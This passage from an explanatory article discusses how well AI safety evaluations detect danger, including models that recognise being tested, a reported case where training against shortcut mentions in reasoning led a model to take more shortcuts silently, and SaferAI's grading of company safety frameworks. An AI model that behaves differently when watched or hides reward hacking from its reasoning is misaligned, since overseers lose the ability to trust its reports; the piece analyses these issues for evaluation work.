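Nobody knows the sensitivity of today's evaluations. Bova and colleagues found the published test results from the evaluators METR and Apollo Research hard to convert into their measure. Planted cases could provide a rough figure. If testers detect 40 per cent of the models built to be one level past the threshold, the sensitivity on that measure is about 0.5. Researchers would first have to agree on what "one level" of danger means, and real abilities don't lie on a single scale.

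### Signs that change because people watch them

Unlike a volcano monitored with a seismometer, an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Its developer can also train it, deliberately or by accident, to stop showing a warning sign. More tests of the same kind won't necessarily fix either problem.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. In its tests, one unreleased model very often considered that it might be in an evaluation. This makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse. Testers can compare cases in which a model mentions being tested with cases in which it doesn't, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

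In October 2026, Google described the effect of training against a warning sign. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often but took more of them without mentioning them. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement in its behaviour.

Training of this kind can make a sign less useful without changing how strongly it indicates danger when it appears. In this hypothetical example, 10 per cent of models are dangerous, and training makes the sign a quarter as common in every model.

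| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that show the sign | 80% | 20% |
| Harmless models that show the sign | 10% | 2.5% |
| Likelihood ratio when the sign appears | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of danger when it doesn't appear | 2% | 8% |

Once developers train models against a warning sign, the sign is still alarming when it appears, but its absence is barely reassuring. A back-test on older models would not reveal this change, because developers had not yet trained those models against the sign.

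A company can protect some of its indicators by never using them in training and by keeping a private set of tests for the final check. It also has to limit how often the results influence development. If staff discard every version that fails the private tests and keep trying until one passes, they are selecting for versions that don't show the warning sign, even if they never train on it. Bova and colleagues expect existing indicators to become less useful over time, so even a good validation result should count only for a set period.

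### Grading the documents

Outsiders can read AI companies' safety frameworks, though they can't inspect most companies' tests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The companies' scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could avoid much of the weakness by using methods their rivals already use. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Unless a company defines this, outsiders can't judge whether its capability thresholds are low enough.

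The grades measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment would work. SaferAI acknowledges that a company could score well for defining a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Similarly, a grader who gave Portland's flood plan full marks for having an evacuation level would do so whether that level was 23 feet or 33.

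The grades also depend on judgement, although they are expressed as percentages. SaferAI's researchers reviewed the scores together until they had few disagreements, which makes the grading more consistent but doesn't show how closely separate raters would have agreed. SaferAI had also helped write the third-placed framework, from the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. Anthropic's score, the highest, is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

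Detailed commitments can also increase a company's risk of penalties, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework. SaferAI reports that xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft thresholds for cyber capabilities.
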